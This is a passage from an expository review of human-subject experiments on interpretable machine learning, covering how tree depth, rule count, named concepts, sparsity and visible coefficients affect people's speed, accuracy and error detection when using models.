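*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) came closer to isolating causes. The team varied the number of leaves from 3 to 11, the number of branches at each split from 2 to 4, and the "question depth" (the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer) from 1 to 7. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles. The 69 participants were AI researchers in Slovenia and informatics staff and students in Croatia, and 52 of them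 completed every task. Everyone answered the same questions, so the team could compare each person's performance on trees that differed in one property.

In the simulation task, people classified an animal from a table of its attributes. Greater question depth slowed people significantly in 13 of 18 comparisons. Adding leaves had a weaker effect and did not slow people down when the answer was near the top of the tree.

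In this task, question depth is the length of the animal's path through the tree, so path length predicted time better than leaf count did.

The number of leaves mattered more when people had to look at more of the tree. In one task, they checked whether the tree agreed with a general statement about a class of animals. In another, they looked for an unusual property within a class, such as being flightless among birds. In these tasks, Piltaver and colleagues found that the effect of leaf count came closer to that of question depth. This fits the contrast between the doctor, who has one patient, and the auditor, who checks the whole tree.

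The study is less informative about accuracy because the simulation task was so easy. People got 97.6% of the 2,070 answers right, and the remaining errors, about 50 spread over 30 questions, are too few to reveal a trend. People may also have relied on what they know about animals, since anyone who reads that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without following the tree.

People made more errors on the harder tasks. They answered correctly 88% of the time when asked which attributes would need to change to move an animal into a different class, and 73% of the time when asked about unusual properties. Accuracy on these tasks tended to fall as question depth increased, but the drop was never statistically significant.

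Data-mining experts answered 96% of the questions about changed attributes correctly, compared with 83% for students, and 89% of the questions about unusual properties, compared with 64%. A simplicity metric gives a tree the same score for both groups. People were also slower and less accurate when checking a negated statement, and Piltaver and colleagues report that this effect was larger than the effect of adding depth, leaves or branches.

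The paper concludes that leaf count is a valid metric for trees of modest size, mainly because leaf count had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings of eleven trees. But those ratings measure people's opinions of the trees rather than how well people performed with them, and the performance data favour question depth over leaf count.

The format of a model can also matter as much as its size. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and rules. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The results favoured decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. Such tables list every combination of conditions separately, so the format that worked best may not have been the most compact.

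Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) similarly found that people described the behaviour of unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than that of ordered lists. Yet a list can be shorter than the equivalent rule set, as it is for the chain-shaped tree.

### Lines and new concepts in rule sets

The psychology of concept learning gives some reason to expect that complicated rules will slow people down. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites Jacob Feldman (2000), who found that how people learn a concept correlates with its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it. For example, "one bathroom and over 800 square feet, or more than one bathroom and over 800 square feet" contains four conditions, but its Boolean complexity is one, because it means the same as "over 800 square feet".

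A rule count measures the rules as written, so it can be much higher than the Boolean complexity of the same model. Learning a concept also differs from applying rules that people can see. Lage and colleagues infer from Feldman's result that people will take longer to process rule sets with more complex logic, and the experiments on aliens test this directly.

The first round of those experiments used only the verification task. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. Lage and colleagues report the second round, which added simulation and counterfactual questions and kept 367 of the 900 people recruited.

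Both rounds had a version about food and one about medicine, and both varied the same properties, including the number of lines in the rule set (2 to 10) and the number of newly defined concepts (one to five). For example, one of the 2018 rule sets had an extra line that defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later rule used the word. Other rule sets left the concept unnamed and repeated the full condition wherever it was needed. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

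| Change to the rule set | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts left unnamed | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

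New concepts slowed people the most. At the 2019 rates, going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds 8 or 9. Repeated conditions had no significant effect in 2019. Designers of rule sets often penalise overlap between rules, which is closely related to repetition, but Lage and colleagues suggest they concentrate on length and new concepts instead.

The comparison between lines and concepts is not quite even. According to the technical report by Lage and colleagues, participants had to use every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. Similarly, the time people took with the trees depended more on the questions they had to answer than on the number of leaves. In both cases, a model's total size includes parts that a person can ignore when predicting one output.

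The estimate for an extra line also fell by about two-thirds between the two rounds, even though mostly the same researchers used very similar material in both. The change in tasks may account for some of this. A designer should not expect each extra rule to add a fixed number of seconds to the time people take.

#### Why named concepts were slower

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concepts were left unnamed. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, since a name lets a reader replace a long condition with a single idea. Each named concept adds a line to the rule set, but that explains only part of the difference. Rule sets in the 2019 experiment had three concepts on average, so at about one second per line, the extra lines would add three seconds. The researchers suggest that the definitions may have made the rule set harder to scan, or that people would rather resolve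 one long line than two short ones.

Cognitive chunks might still help experts who use the concepts every day. "CIA" helps someone remember a string of letters because they already know the name, whereas participants had only just read that "windy" meant checking the news or coughing. Lage and colleagues recommend testing whether familiarity changes the result.

Defining a long condition once and reusing its name can shorten a rule set and so improve its score on metrics that count length, but the people in these experiments took longer with named concepts.

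#### The missing effect on accuracy

No kind of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiments. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people facing a harder rule set took more time instead of making more mistakes. In their pilot studies, time limits greatly reduced accuracy. A rule set that takes longer to use could therefore cause more errors for someone in a hurry, although the main experiments did not test this.

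The choice of participants also made errors less likely. The study included only people who answered all three practice questions correctly in one of two rounds, which excluded well over half of the recruits. The researchers wanted participants who could already use rule sets, because the intended users of such models are often trained experts, but this limits what the study can show about accuracy among people in general.

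An effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. In the 2019 estimates, going from two output terms to five lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 30% in the food version and 34% in the medical one. Neither result was significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests, but an effect of that size would matter in practice. The estimated effects of extra lines were close to zero. The type of question had a much larger effect than any of these. In the experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were at least three-quarters lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions.

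In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell as the number of lines increased but rose as the number of concepts increased. In the medical version, both trends remained statistically significant after correction for all thirty tests in the paper. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. If so, the metric that best predicts response time could predict accuracy poorly, or even in the wrong direction.

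#### A mix-up between the two versions

The text of the 2019 conference paper says that the size of the rule set, measured by the number of lines and output terms, significantly affected response time only in the food version, but the paper's table of results shows significant effects only in the medical version.

The technical report by Lage and colleagues has the same text, with exact p-values in its table. For the number of lines, the p-value is 0.000014 in the medical version and 0.0032 in the food version. With 66 tests, the corrected threshold is about 0.00076, so only the medical result is significant. Three other statements in the text, about verification questions, counterfactual questions and ratings of unnamed concepts, are reversed in the same way. The labels "food" and "medicine" were most likely swapped in either the text or the tables, but the report doesn't show which. The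 swap makes little practical difference, because an extra line adds an estimated 1.0 seconds in one version and 1.2 seconds in the other.

### Neural networks with a sparse last layer

A person cannot work through a large neural network by hand, but may be able to follow its final step. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) treats an image classifier as two parts. The first turns an image into 2,048 numbers, called deep features, which respond to different visual patterns. The second, the decision layer, is a linear model that combines these features into a score for each class of object.

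Researchers left the first part of each network unchanged and fitted a new decision layer with a combined L1 and L2 penalty, which allowed the layer to use only 20 to 30 features per class. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network's accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

To test simulation, the team showed crowd workers images illustrating five of the features that the model used for a class, along with each feature's weight, but not the class name. Workers then chose which of three photographs matched best, and were correct if the model also gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Across 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original dense layer, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

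This is the largest effect of sparsity on accuracy in any of these experiments, but it is unlikely to be because workers had less to take in, since they saw five features in both conditions. The researchers drew those five at random from a list of the features with the largest weights, which was the same length for each layer.

A better explanation is that a few features account for more of a sparse model's predictions than a dense one's. When Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to its ten most heavily weighted features per class, the sparse layer's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8%, while the dense layer's fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. Five features from a dense layer leave out much of what determines the prediction, however carefully someone reads them.

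The sparse layer may also select features that are easier to recognise. For the class "quill", it appeared to favour features that respond to feather-like textures and to the glass bottle in the background. Some of the benefit could therefore come from which features remain rather than how many.

The experiment compared one sparse layer with one dense layer, so it does not show whether cutting 30 features to 10 would help people further. Workers could tell which photograph the final step would favour, but most of the network, which computes the deep features, was as opaque as before.

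### A linear model that people could not simulate

A linear form does not guarantee that people can predict a model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used a logistic regression that labels hotel reviews as genuine or fake by giving each word a weight. The model is right 87.8% of the time, compared with about 60% for people. Since people have few reliable intuitions about fake reviews, they would have to learn how the model behaves by studying it.

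Each participant practised on 20 reviews and was tested on 10, with one test review after every two practice reviews. During practice, one group saw the words in each review highlighted according to their weights, while a control group saw no highlighting. Neither group saw highlighting on the test reviews. The highlighting group predicted the model's label correctly 54.5% of the time, and the control group 53.1%. Both rates are close to chance, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

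The weights may have helped with a different task, in which participants edited a review to make the model less confident in its label. In the test, people who had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the control group, although the two groups changed the label about equally often (16% and 15% of reviews). Arora and colleagues argue that someone can learn which words push a prediction up or down without knowing how all the words combine. That is enough to make some useful edits, but predicting the label correctly depends on the combined effect of all the words.

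This doesn't contradict the results of Slack and colleagues, whose participants correctly predicted a logistic regression's output 64% of the time. Those participants could see the whole model, which had at most five features. Participants in the review study had to remember what they had seen of a model with a weight for every word. People in an earlier experiment on text models by Hase and Bansal also reported difficulty remembering what they had learned in training.

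Arora and colleagues did not vary the number of words in the model, so their study can't show whether a sparser model would have been easier to simulate. It does support Lipton's point that linear models are not automatically interpretable. It also shows why a simulation score depends on whether people can still see the model when they make their prediction.

### What the counts predict, and for which sizes

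| What varied | Range | Response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the path through a tree | 1 to 7 | Rises | Falls in harder tasks, not significantly |
| Leaves of a tree | 3 to 11 | Rises, except for easy questions | No clear effect |
| Operations in a tree | Two to five features in the data | Rises | Falls |
| Lines in a rule set | 2 to 10 | Rises | Falls in 2018, no effect in 2019 |
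| New concepts in a rule set | 1 to 5 | Rises most | Rises in 2018, no effect in 2019 |
| Features per class in a decision layer | About 20 to 30, or 2,048 | Not reported | Much higher with the sparse layer |

The counts predict people's speed fairly reliably. The best ones measure the work a particular prediction requires, such as the length of the path followed through a tree or the number of concepts a reader has to look up. Total size is a weaker guide when a person can skip most of the model, and a more useful one when the task involves the whole model.

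The clearest evidence that people predict smaller models more accurately comes from operation counts in trees, the comparison of linear models with two and eight features, and the sparse decision layer. The studies of rule sets and of small trees would have had trouble detecting an effect, because their participants were selected for ability or almost everybody answered their questions correctly. Slack and colleagues excluded only 7% of their recruits and had far more errors to analyse. The decline in accuracy they found for trees may therefore be a better guide to how the general public would do than the lack of an effect among the selected participants in the 2019 rule-set study.

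Many models that researchers call interpretable are larger than those in these experiments. The trees in the benchmark by Billa and colleagues could be six questions deep, which allows up to 64 leaves, almost six times as many as in the largest tree that Piltaver and colleagues tested. Wu and colleagues describe trees with average path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate, but no question in Piltaver's study required a path longer than seven. People would presumably be even slower on such trees. How quickly their accuracy would fall is unknown, and it may not fall steadily, since a person who loses their place on a long path can reach the wrong leaf even after answering the earlier questions carefully.

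Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules from a tree ensemble, which is within the range of rule counts tested. But using those rules also involves adding up weights, whereas the participants who read about aliens only had to find the right line. The experiments on rule sets therefore provide little evidence of how accurately people would predict the ten-rule model.

The way rules were presented affected people's performance in ways that no count would capture. In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues tried different layouts and colours, wrote the rules as paragraphs, and put each rule's conclusion before its condition. All of these choices affected response time and accuracy, even though the model's logic stayed the same.

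## Do simple, visible models help people catch mistakes?

Being able to predict a model's output is different from knowing when to distrust it. A doctor or loan officer who works with a model usually already has its prediction and has to decide whether to accept it. In three of the four apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the model's workings corrected a large error less than people who could not. The researchers had expected a short model with visible workings to help, because someone who can see how it arrives at a price should notice when the price makes no sense.

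### The same prices in four presentations

The team recruited about 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the data. In the first three experiments, participants saw a pricing model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either visible or hidden.

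The two models had to give participants the same predictions, so the team built the larger model from the smaller one. They kept the smaller model's weights for bathrooms and floor area and its $260,000 subtraction, then fitted weights for the other six features. Each model explains 82% of the variation in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the team chose ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed. All participants could see all eight features of every apartment, whichever model they had.

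This design separates the number of features from whether the coefficients appear on the screen, two properties that people often conflate when they call a model simple. The number of features is a simplicity metric, but it doesn't reflect whether the coefficients are shown, which is a display choice.

The 1,250 people in experiment 1 practised on ten apartments and learned the true sale price after each one. They then went through twelve new apartments without this feedback. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

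### An apartment with too many bathrooms

The last two of the twelve apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The stranger one was the invented apartment described earlier, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at

3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms that a one-bedroom apartment has little use for. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom may work well enough for ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms tend to come with extra bedrooms. The eight-feature model includes bedrooms, but it adds each feature's contribution separately, so it can't account for the unusual ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms either. It prices the apartment at $1,475,960, and participants saw both models' prices rounded to $1.5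 million.

The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model values it at $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000.

### Predicting the model and following it

The table gives average distances for the ten ordinary apartments in experiment 1, in thousands of dollars.

| Model shown | Guess of the model's price, from the model's price | Own estimate, from the model's price | Own estimate, from the true price |
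|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were by far the best at simulation. Their average error was about half that of people who saw eight coefficients. People who saw eight did worse than those who saw none, so showing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. Reducing the number of features helped most when people could see the coefficients.

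Simulating the model better did not help people use it better. On these ten apartments, the model's average error was about $180,000, and people would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would stay closer to the visible two-feature model than to the hidden eight-feature one. People's estimates differed from the visible model's by $155,000 and from the hidden model's by $151,000, a difference that chance could easily explain.

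Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants who lived elsewhere. The results were much the same.

Experiment 3 used a different measure of how closely people follow a model. Someone may end up close to the model's price because they moved towards it, or because they already agreed with it. To tell these apart, the team asked 1,000 people for an estimate before and after they saw the model's price, and calculated

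weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the final one and *m* the model's price. If a person starts at $900,000, sees $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. Again, the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model did not differ significantly. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

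Those two models differ in both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients. The statistics in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' appendix allow a separate look at visibility. In experiment 1, people who could see the coefficients deviated slightly more from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments than people who could not (p = 0.016). In experiment 3, the published statistics imply that people gave more weight to models with visible coefficients (p = 0.001). Visibility may well affect how closely people follow a model, but the direction of the effect differed between the two experiments.

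### Correcting the large error

For the three-bathroom apartment, following the model was a mistake. The four groups in experiment 1 gave average estimates from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, all below the model's $1.5 million. People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), so they corrected the error less. The same happened in experiment 2 (p < 0.001). The team had expected visible coefficients to help.

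The results for the two-bathroom apartment are harder to interpret. In both experiments, people with visible coefficients made estimates further from the true price than people with hidden coefficients did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price. These findings seem to conflict, because anyone who guesses between the two prices can only move away from one by moving towards the other. For this apartment, people with any model made less accurate estimates than people without one.

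These figures measure only how far people's prices were from the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a participant who gave a lower price may not have understood why the model's was too high.

### Overload and anchoring

Experiment 3 did not reproduce the disadvantage of visible coefficients. For the three-bathroom apartment, the difference between visible and hidden models was close to zero (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why experiments 1 and 2 might have had different results.

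One proposed explanation is visual information overload. With coefficients on the screen, people have more to look at and may miss the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number a person has just seen. In experiments 1 and 2, people gave their final estimate while their own guess of the model's price was still on display. Those who had guessed accurately had a high number in front of them. People with hidden coefficients had often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so their guesses were lower.

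Experiment 3 removed both influences. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, which gave them a chance to notice the strange apartment without distraction. When they made their final estimate, the earlier number on the screen was their own first estimate. The result could reflect overload, anchoring or a mixture of the two. The experiment also had a shorter practice phase, with three apartments instead of ten.

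Experiment 4 did more to separate them. Its 800 participants saw only the two-feature model, again with visible or hidden coefficients, and did not guess the model's price, so no such guess could anchor their estimates. Half of them saw a message in red next to the unusual apartments pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The two unusual apartments were the 726-square-foot one and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table shows average estimates in millions of dollars.

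| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price, rounded | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Visible coefficients, no message | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Hidden coefficients, no message | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Visible coefficients, message | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Hidden coefficients, message | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the message, the disadvantage returned. People with visible coefficients took about $70,000 off the model's price for each apartment, while people with hidden ones took off about $180,000. The effect therefore doesn't require anchoring on a simulated price, although such anchoring may have added to it in the earlier experiments.

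With the message, the gap closed completely for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it narrowed from about $110,000 to about $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant, but a drop of this size could itself be due to chance.

The message result fits the idea that overload had kept people from noticing the layout, but it also fits other explanations. For example, some participants may have trusted the price more because they could check the arithmetic, and a red warning would make them reconsider as well. The team did not record where people looked or ask them to think aloud, and acknowledges that this limits what it can say about their reasoning.

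The overload account also doesn't fit the earlier experiments well. If extra numbers on the screen hide an odd apartment, people should miss it more often with eight coefficients than with two, but the team saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection. It therefore dropped the eight-feature model from experiment 4, so the experiment meant to test overload compared no visible coefficients with only two, which is not many. A group that saw irrelevant numbers in place of coefficients would have made a better test.

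Even the people who saw the warning probably corrected too little. Their average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment was $1.27 million, almost twice the sale price of the slightly larger apartment with two bathrooms. One sale is a rough guide, but it suggests that the warning removed the difference between the groups but left most of the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate before they see the model, and hide the coefficients until someone requests them. Experiment 4 gives some support for flagging unusual cases, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A real system would need a second model to find such cases, and that model would miss some and flag some ordinary ones by mistake.

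The model overpriced all the unusual apartments for the same reason, their number of bathrooms. Visible coefficients might help more with other mistakes. For example, a buyer who can see that a model uses only bathrooms and floor area may be quicker to realise that it does not account for fire damage. These experiments did not test that kind of mistake.

### Choosing the more accurate model

Sometimes people have to catch a bad choice of model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether simple models make that choice easier in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Their 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, compared pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants did not know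 which listings each model was trained on. They saw bar charts of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would do better in the real world.

The charts came from four sources. The first two were linear models, LASSO and ridge regression, and their charts showed the models' own weights. Ridge regression uses the L2 penalty instead and so keeps nearly all of its weights. The third source was SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. The fourth was a placebo that used random numbers in place of importances. Half the participants saw models of "dense" data with 19 numeric features, and the other half saw models of "sparse" data with eight more features, most of them categorical. Here "sparse" describes the data, not the number of non-zero weights in a model.

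| Source of the chart | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| LASSO | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the dense data, all three real explanations beat the placebo, a chart of random numbers, by a few points, and ridge regression did best. On the sparse data, both linear models did worse than the placebo, which scored 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for how a chart with no information could score that well. The screen also showed each model's error on the price of the example listing, and the model with the smaller error was the right choice in six of the ten sparse examples. People shown the placebo may have relied on that number, despite instructions not to. If so, the ridge charts led people away from a useful clue.

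The charts displayed between 1 and 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that this number affected people's choices. They contrast this with the advantage of few features in the apartment experiments, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed how many features the model used, while Dinu and colleagues changed how many the chart displayed and kept the model the same size. A short chart of a large model leaves out some of the model's features, so it may be easier to read but less informative.

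They also describe ridge regression as the simplest of their explanations, which is debatable because LASSO has fewer non-zero weights. Their study is therefore better evidence against trusting a model type for its reputation as readable than against sparsity. The task was also hard to do with bar charts, because people had to recognise from the importances alone that a model had learned the wrong city's prices.

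### Image models built from prototypes

Designers of image classifiers have tried to make neural networks easier to understand by having them compare parts of a photograph with examples. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two such models on pictures of birds. Both use prototypes, small patches of training photographs that the model treats as typical of a species. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. It finds the region of a new photograph that best matches each prototype, scores the similarity, and adds up the weighted scores. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where each branch depends on whether a certain patch appears in the photograph.

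The tree has 511 questions, but a photograph passes through at most ten. People in pilot studies found even ten overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed participants the model's answers up to the last two questions and asked them to answer those two. This left four possible species, and participants chose the right one 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For ProtoPNet, participants saw four candidate species with the explanation for each and chose the right one 54.5% of the time. In both tests, the model had classified the photograph correctly.

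Participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly in a warm-up exercise with an ordinary small tree, so the tree format did not cause their trouble with ProtoTree. The difficulty seems to lie in the individual questions at each step of the tree. When people rated how similar a prototype was to the matching region of the photograph, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores. A person can follow a path of ten steps and still not see why the model answered "yes" at any of them. Path length therefore doesn't measure whether a model meets Lipton's requirement of decomposability, which is that each step makes sense.

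In a separate task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, they accepted 66.0% of correct predictions and 62.8% of wrong ones, so its explanations barely helped people distinguish between them.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. That may be right, but no group judged the predictions without explanations. People might accept most of a computer's answers about unfamiliar birds even without an explanation.

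These tests, each with 50 participants, show that an interpretable-by-design model can fail at one of the main jobs people want it for, at least when its users are crowd workers who know little about birds. None of the tests varied the number of prototypes or questions, so they don't show whether a smaller prototype model would be easier to check.

### Reading a model as an auditor

Defenders of readable models can reply that these experiments used the wrong participants and the wrong task. The participants were laypeople who used a model to judge one case at a time, whereas an expert auditor reads the whole model before anyone relies on it and looks for parts that make no sense.

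Rudin, the best-known advocate of models that are interpretable by design, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that trying to explain black boxes instead of building such models perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm in medicine and criminal justice. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Her proposal does not depend on laypeople making better estimates when they can see a model's formula.

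Through this kind of reading, researchers discovered that the pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. They first saw this pattern about two decades before the additive model described earlier, in a project that compared several kinds of model. The most accurate was a neural network. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another model learned rules from the same data and was less accurate, but anyone could read it. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed this rule to the doctors, who traced it to the prompt care that such patients receive.

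Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the project, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. He also infers that if the rule learner had picked up the pattern, the neural network probably had too. The readable model therefore exposed a likely danger in the unreadable one. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients would have received the same aggressive care, making the prediction look correct. The team went ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression, even though they were less accurate. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could correct that error by changing one weight.

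The apartment experiments offer a smaller example of this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they found it easy to invent apartments the model would overprice, because they could see how much it added to the price for an extra bathroom. Seeing the coefficients helped the researchers predict where the model would fail, even though it made laypeople worse at correcting a single price. A company could reasonably give its auditors the full formula and leave it off the screen its sales staff use.

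This is a good argument for making models readable, but there is less evidence for it than there is experimental evidence about laypeople. The asthma rule is one success, and there is no record of how many bad patterns the same readers missed. Caruana raises this worry himself when he asks what else the network might have learned that the rule learner did not. The rule was also unusually easy to question, since a reader needs no medical training to find it odd. A harmful rule about the interaction of two blood tests might look sensible.

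Evidence from people with relevant training is mixed. The data-mining experts in the study by Piltaver and colleagues were much better than students at finding unusual properties in a tree, which suggests that crowd workers are a poor guide to what trained auditors can do. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which data scientists placed too much trust in two interpretability tools, one for additive models and the other SHAP, and misused them. Neither study tested specialists in the model's subject, such as doctors, who would be the ones to recognise a medical absurdity.

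To test this directly, researchers would plant known errors in readable and unreadable models of equal accuracy, give the models to specialists, and count the errors the specialists found. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test with flaws planted in clinical models, but the auditor is a language model that can only send inputs to the clinical model and see its predictions. In an earlier study with simulated neural networks, the same researchers found that a language model with a calculation tool did equally well whether it saw a network's weights or could only query the network.

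If that result holds for real clinical models, an auditor that can run thousands of queries may have less need to see inside a model than Rudin assumes. But a neural network's weights are not readable the way a rule list is, so the comparison doesn't show whether a readable model would have been easier to audit. The researchers also warn that a faithful description of a model may not be true of patients, because the model may have learned noise. In the asthma case, the rule described the data correctly, but doctors had to explain why a hospital should not act on it.

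## What people prefer and what they understand

The researchers questioned the asthma rule because it looked wrong to them. Designers rely on similar impressions when they show people a model and ask whether it seems clear, sensible or easy to use. Like a count of rules, these ratings are a proxy for understanding. Someone may give a rule list top marks for clarity because it has a tidy layout, uses familiar words or reaches a conclusion they already believed.

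Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, which amounts to simulation. They call it more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their extreme example is a model that gives every case the most common answer. Anyone can apply it, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

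Ratings and performance sometimes agree. People in the experiments by Lage and colleagues gave worse ratings to the rule sets that took them longer. But for the trees that Piltaver and colleagues tested, ratings followed leaf count while speed depended more on path length. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recorded people's confidence separately from their estimates of what an apartment was worth. Ratings are themselves a proxy for understanding, so they aren't enough on their own to validate a simplicity metric.

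### Do people prefer smaller models?

In a passage that Fürnkranz and colleagues quote, Pazzani complained in 2000 that there had been "no study that shows that people find smaller models more comprehensible". He added that nobody had shown size to be the only thing that mattered. Later experiments with trees and rule sets found that people work faster with smaller models, which partly answers his first complaint, but still nobody has shown that size is all that matters.

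Kononenko had already found in 1993 that some doctors rejected the rules a decision-tree algorithm had learned because they thought the rules were too short. They preferred the output of a naive Bayes classifier, which was more complex by any count of features. It gave a weight for every attribute and separated the attributes that supported the conclusion from those that opposed it.

Freitas (2013) reviewed several types of model and criticised the use of size as the only measure of interpretability. One problem is that size doesn't reflect what a model's conditions mean. Pazzani and colleagues (2001) found that experts were more willing to accept rules in which each attribute pushed the prediction in the expected direction. A loan officer might reject a rule that treats a high income as a reason to refuse credit but accept one that treats it as a reason to lend, even if the two rules are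 the same length and so score the same on any metric based on length.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models, some about labour agreements and some about contact lenses. The students found larger models easier to understand for labour agreements but smaller ones easier for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson attributed this to background knowledge, since they expected the students to know something about work but little about lenses. Readers who know a topic may see an extra step in a model as an extra reason, rather than one more thing to work out. This explanation is plausible, but with only two topics, some other difference between them could have produced the reversal. The survey also recorded the students' preferences, so it doesn't show whether they would have used the larger models correctly.

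Fürnkranz and colleagues ran a larger test with crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. For each question, workers saw a short rule and a longer one that covered about the same number of cases, and judged which was more plausible. One pair described edible mushrooms. The short rule used only smell, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. The researchers chose topics that people could understand without being able to check the rules from memory.

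In the table, Kendall's τ measures how closely people's preferences followed the difference in length. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| What the rules predict | Pairs of rules | Judgements | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
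| Whether a film has good ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

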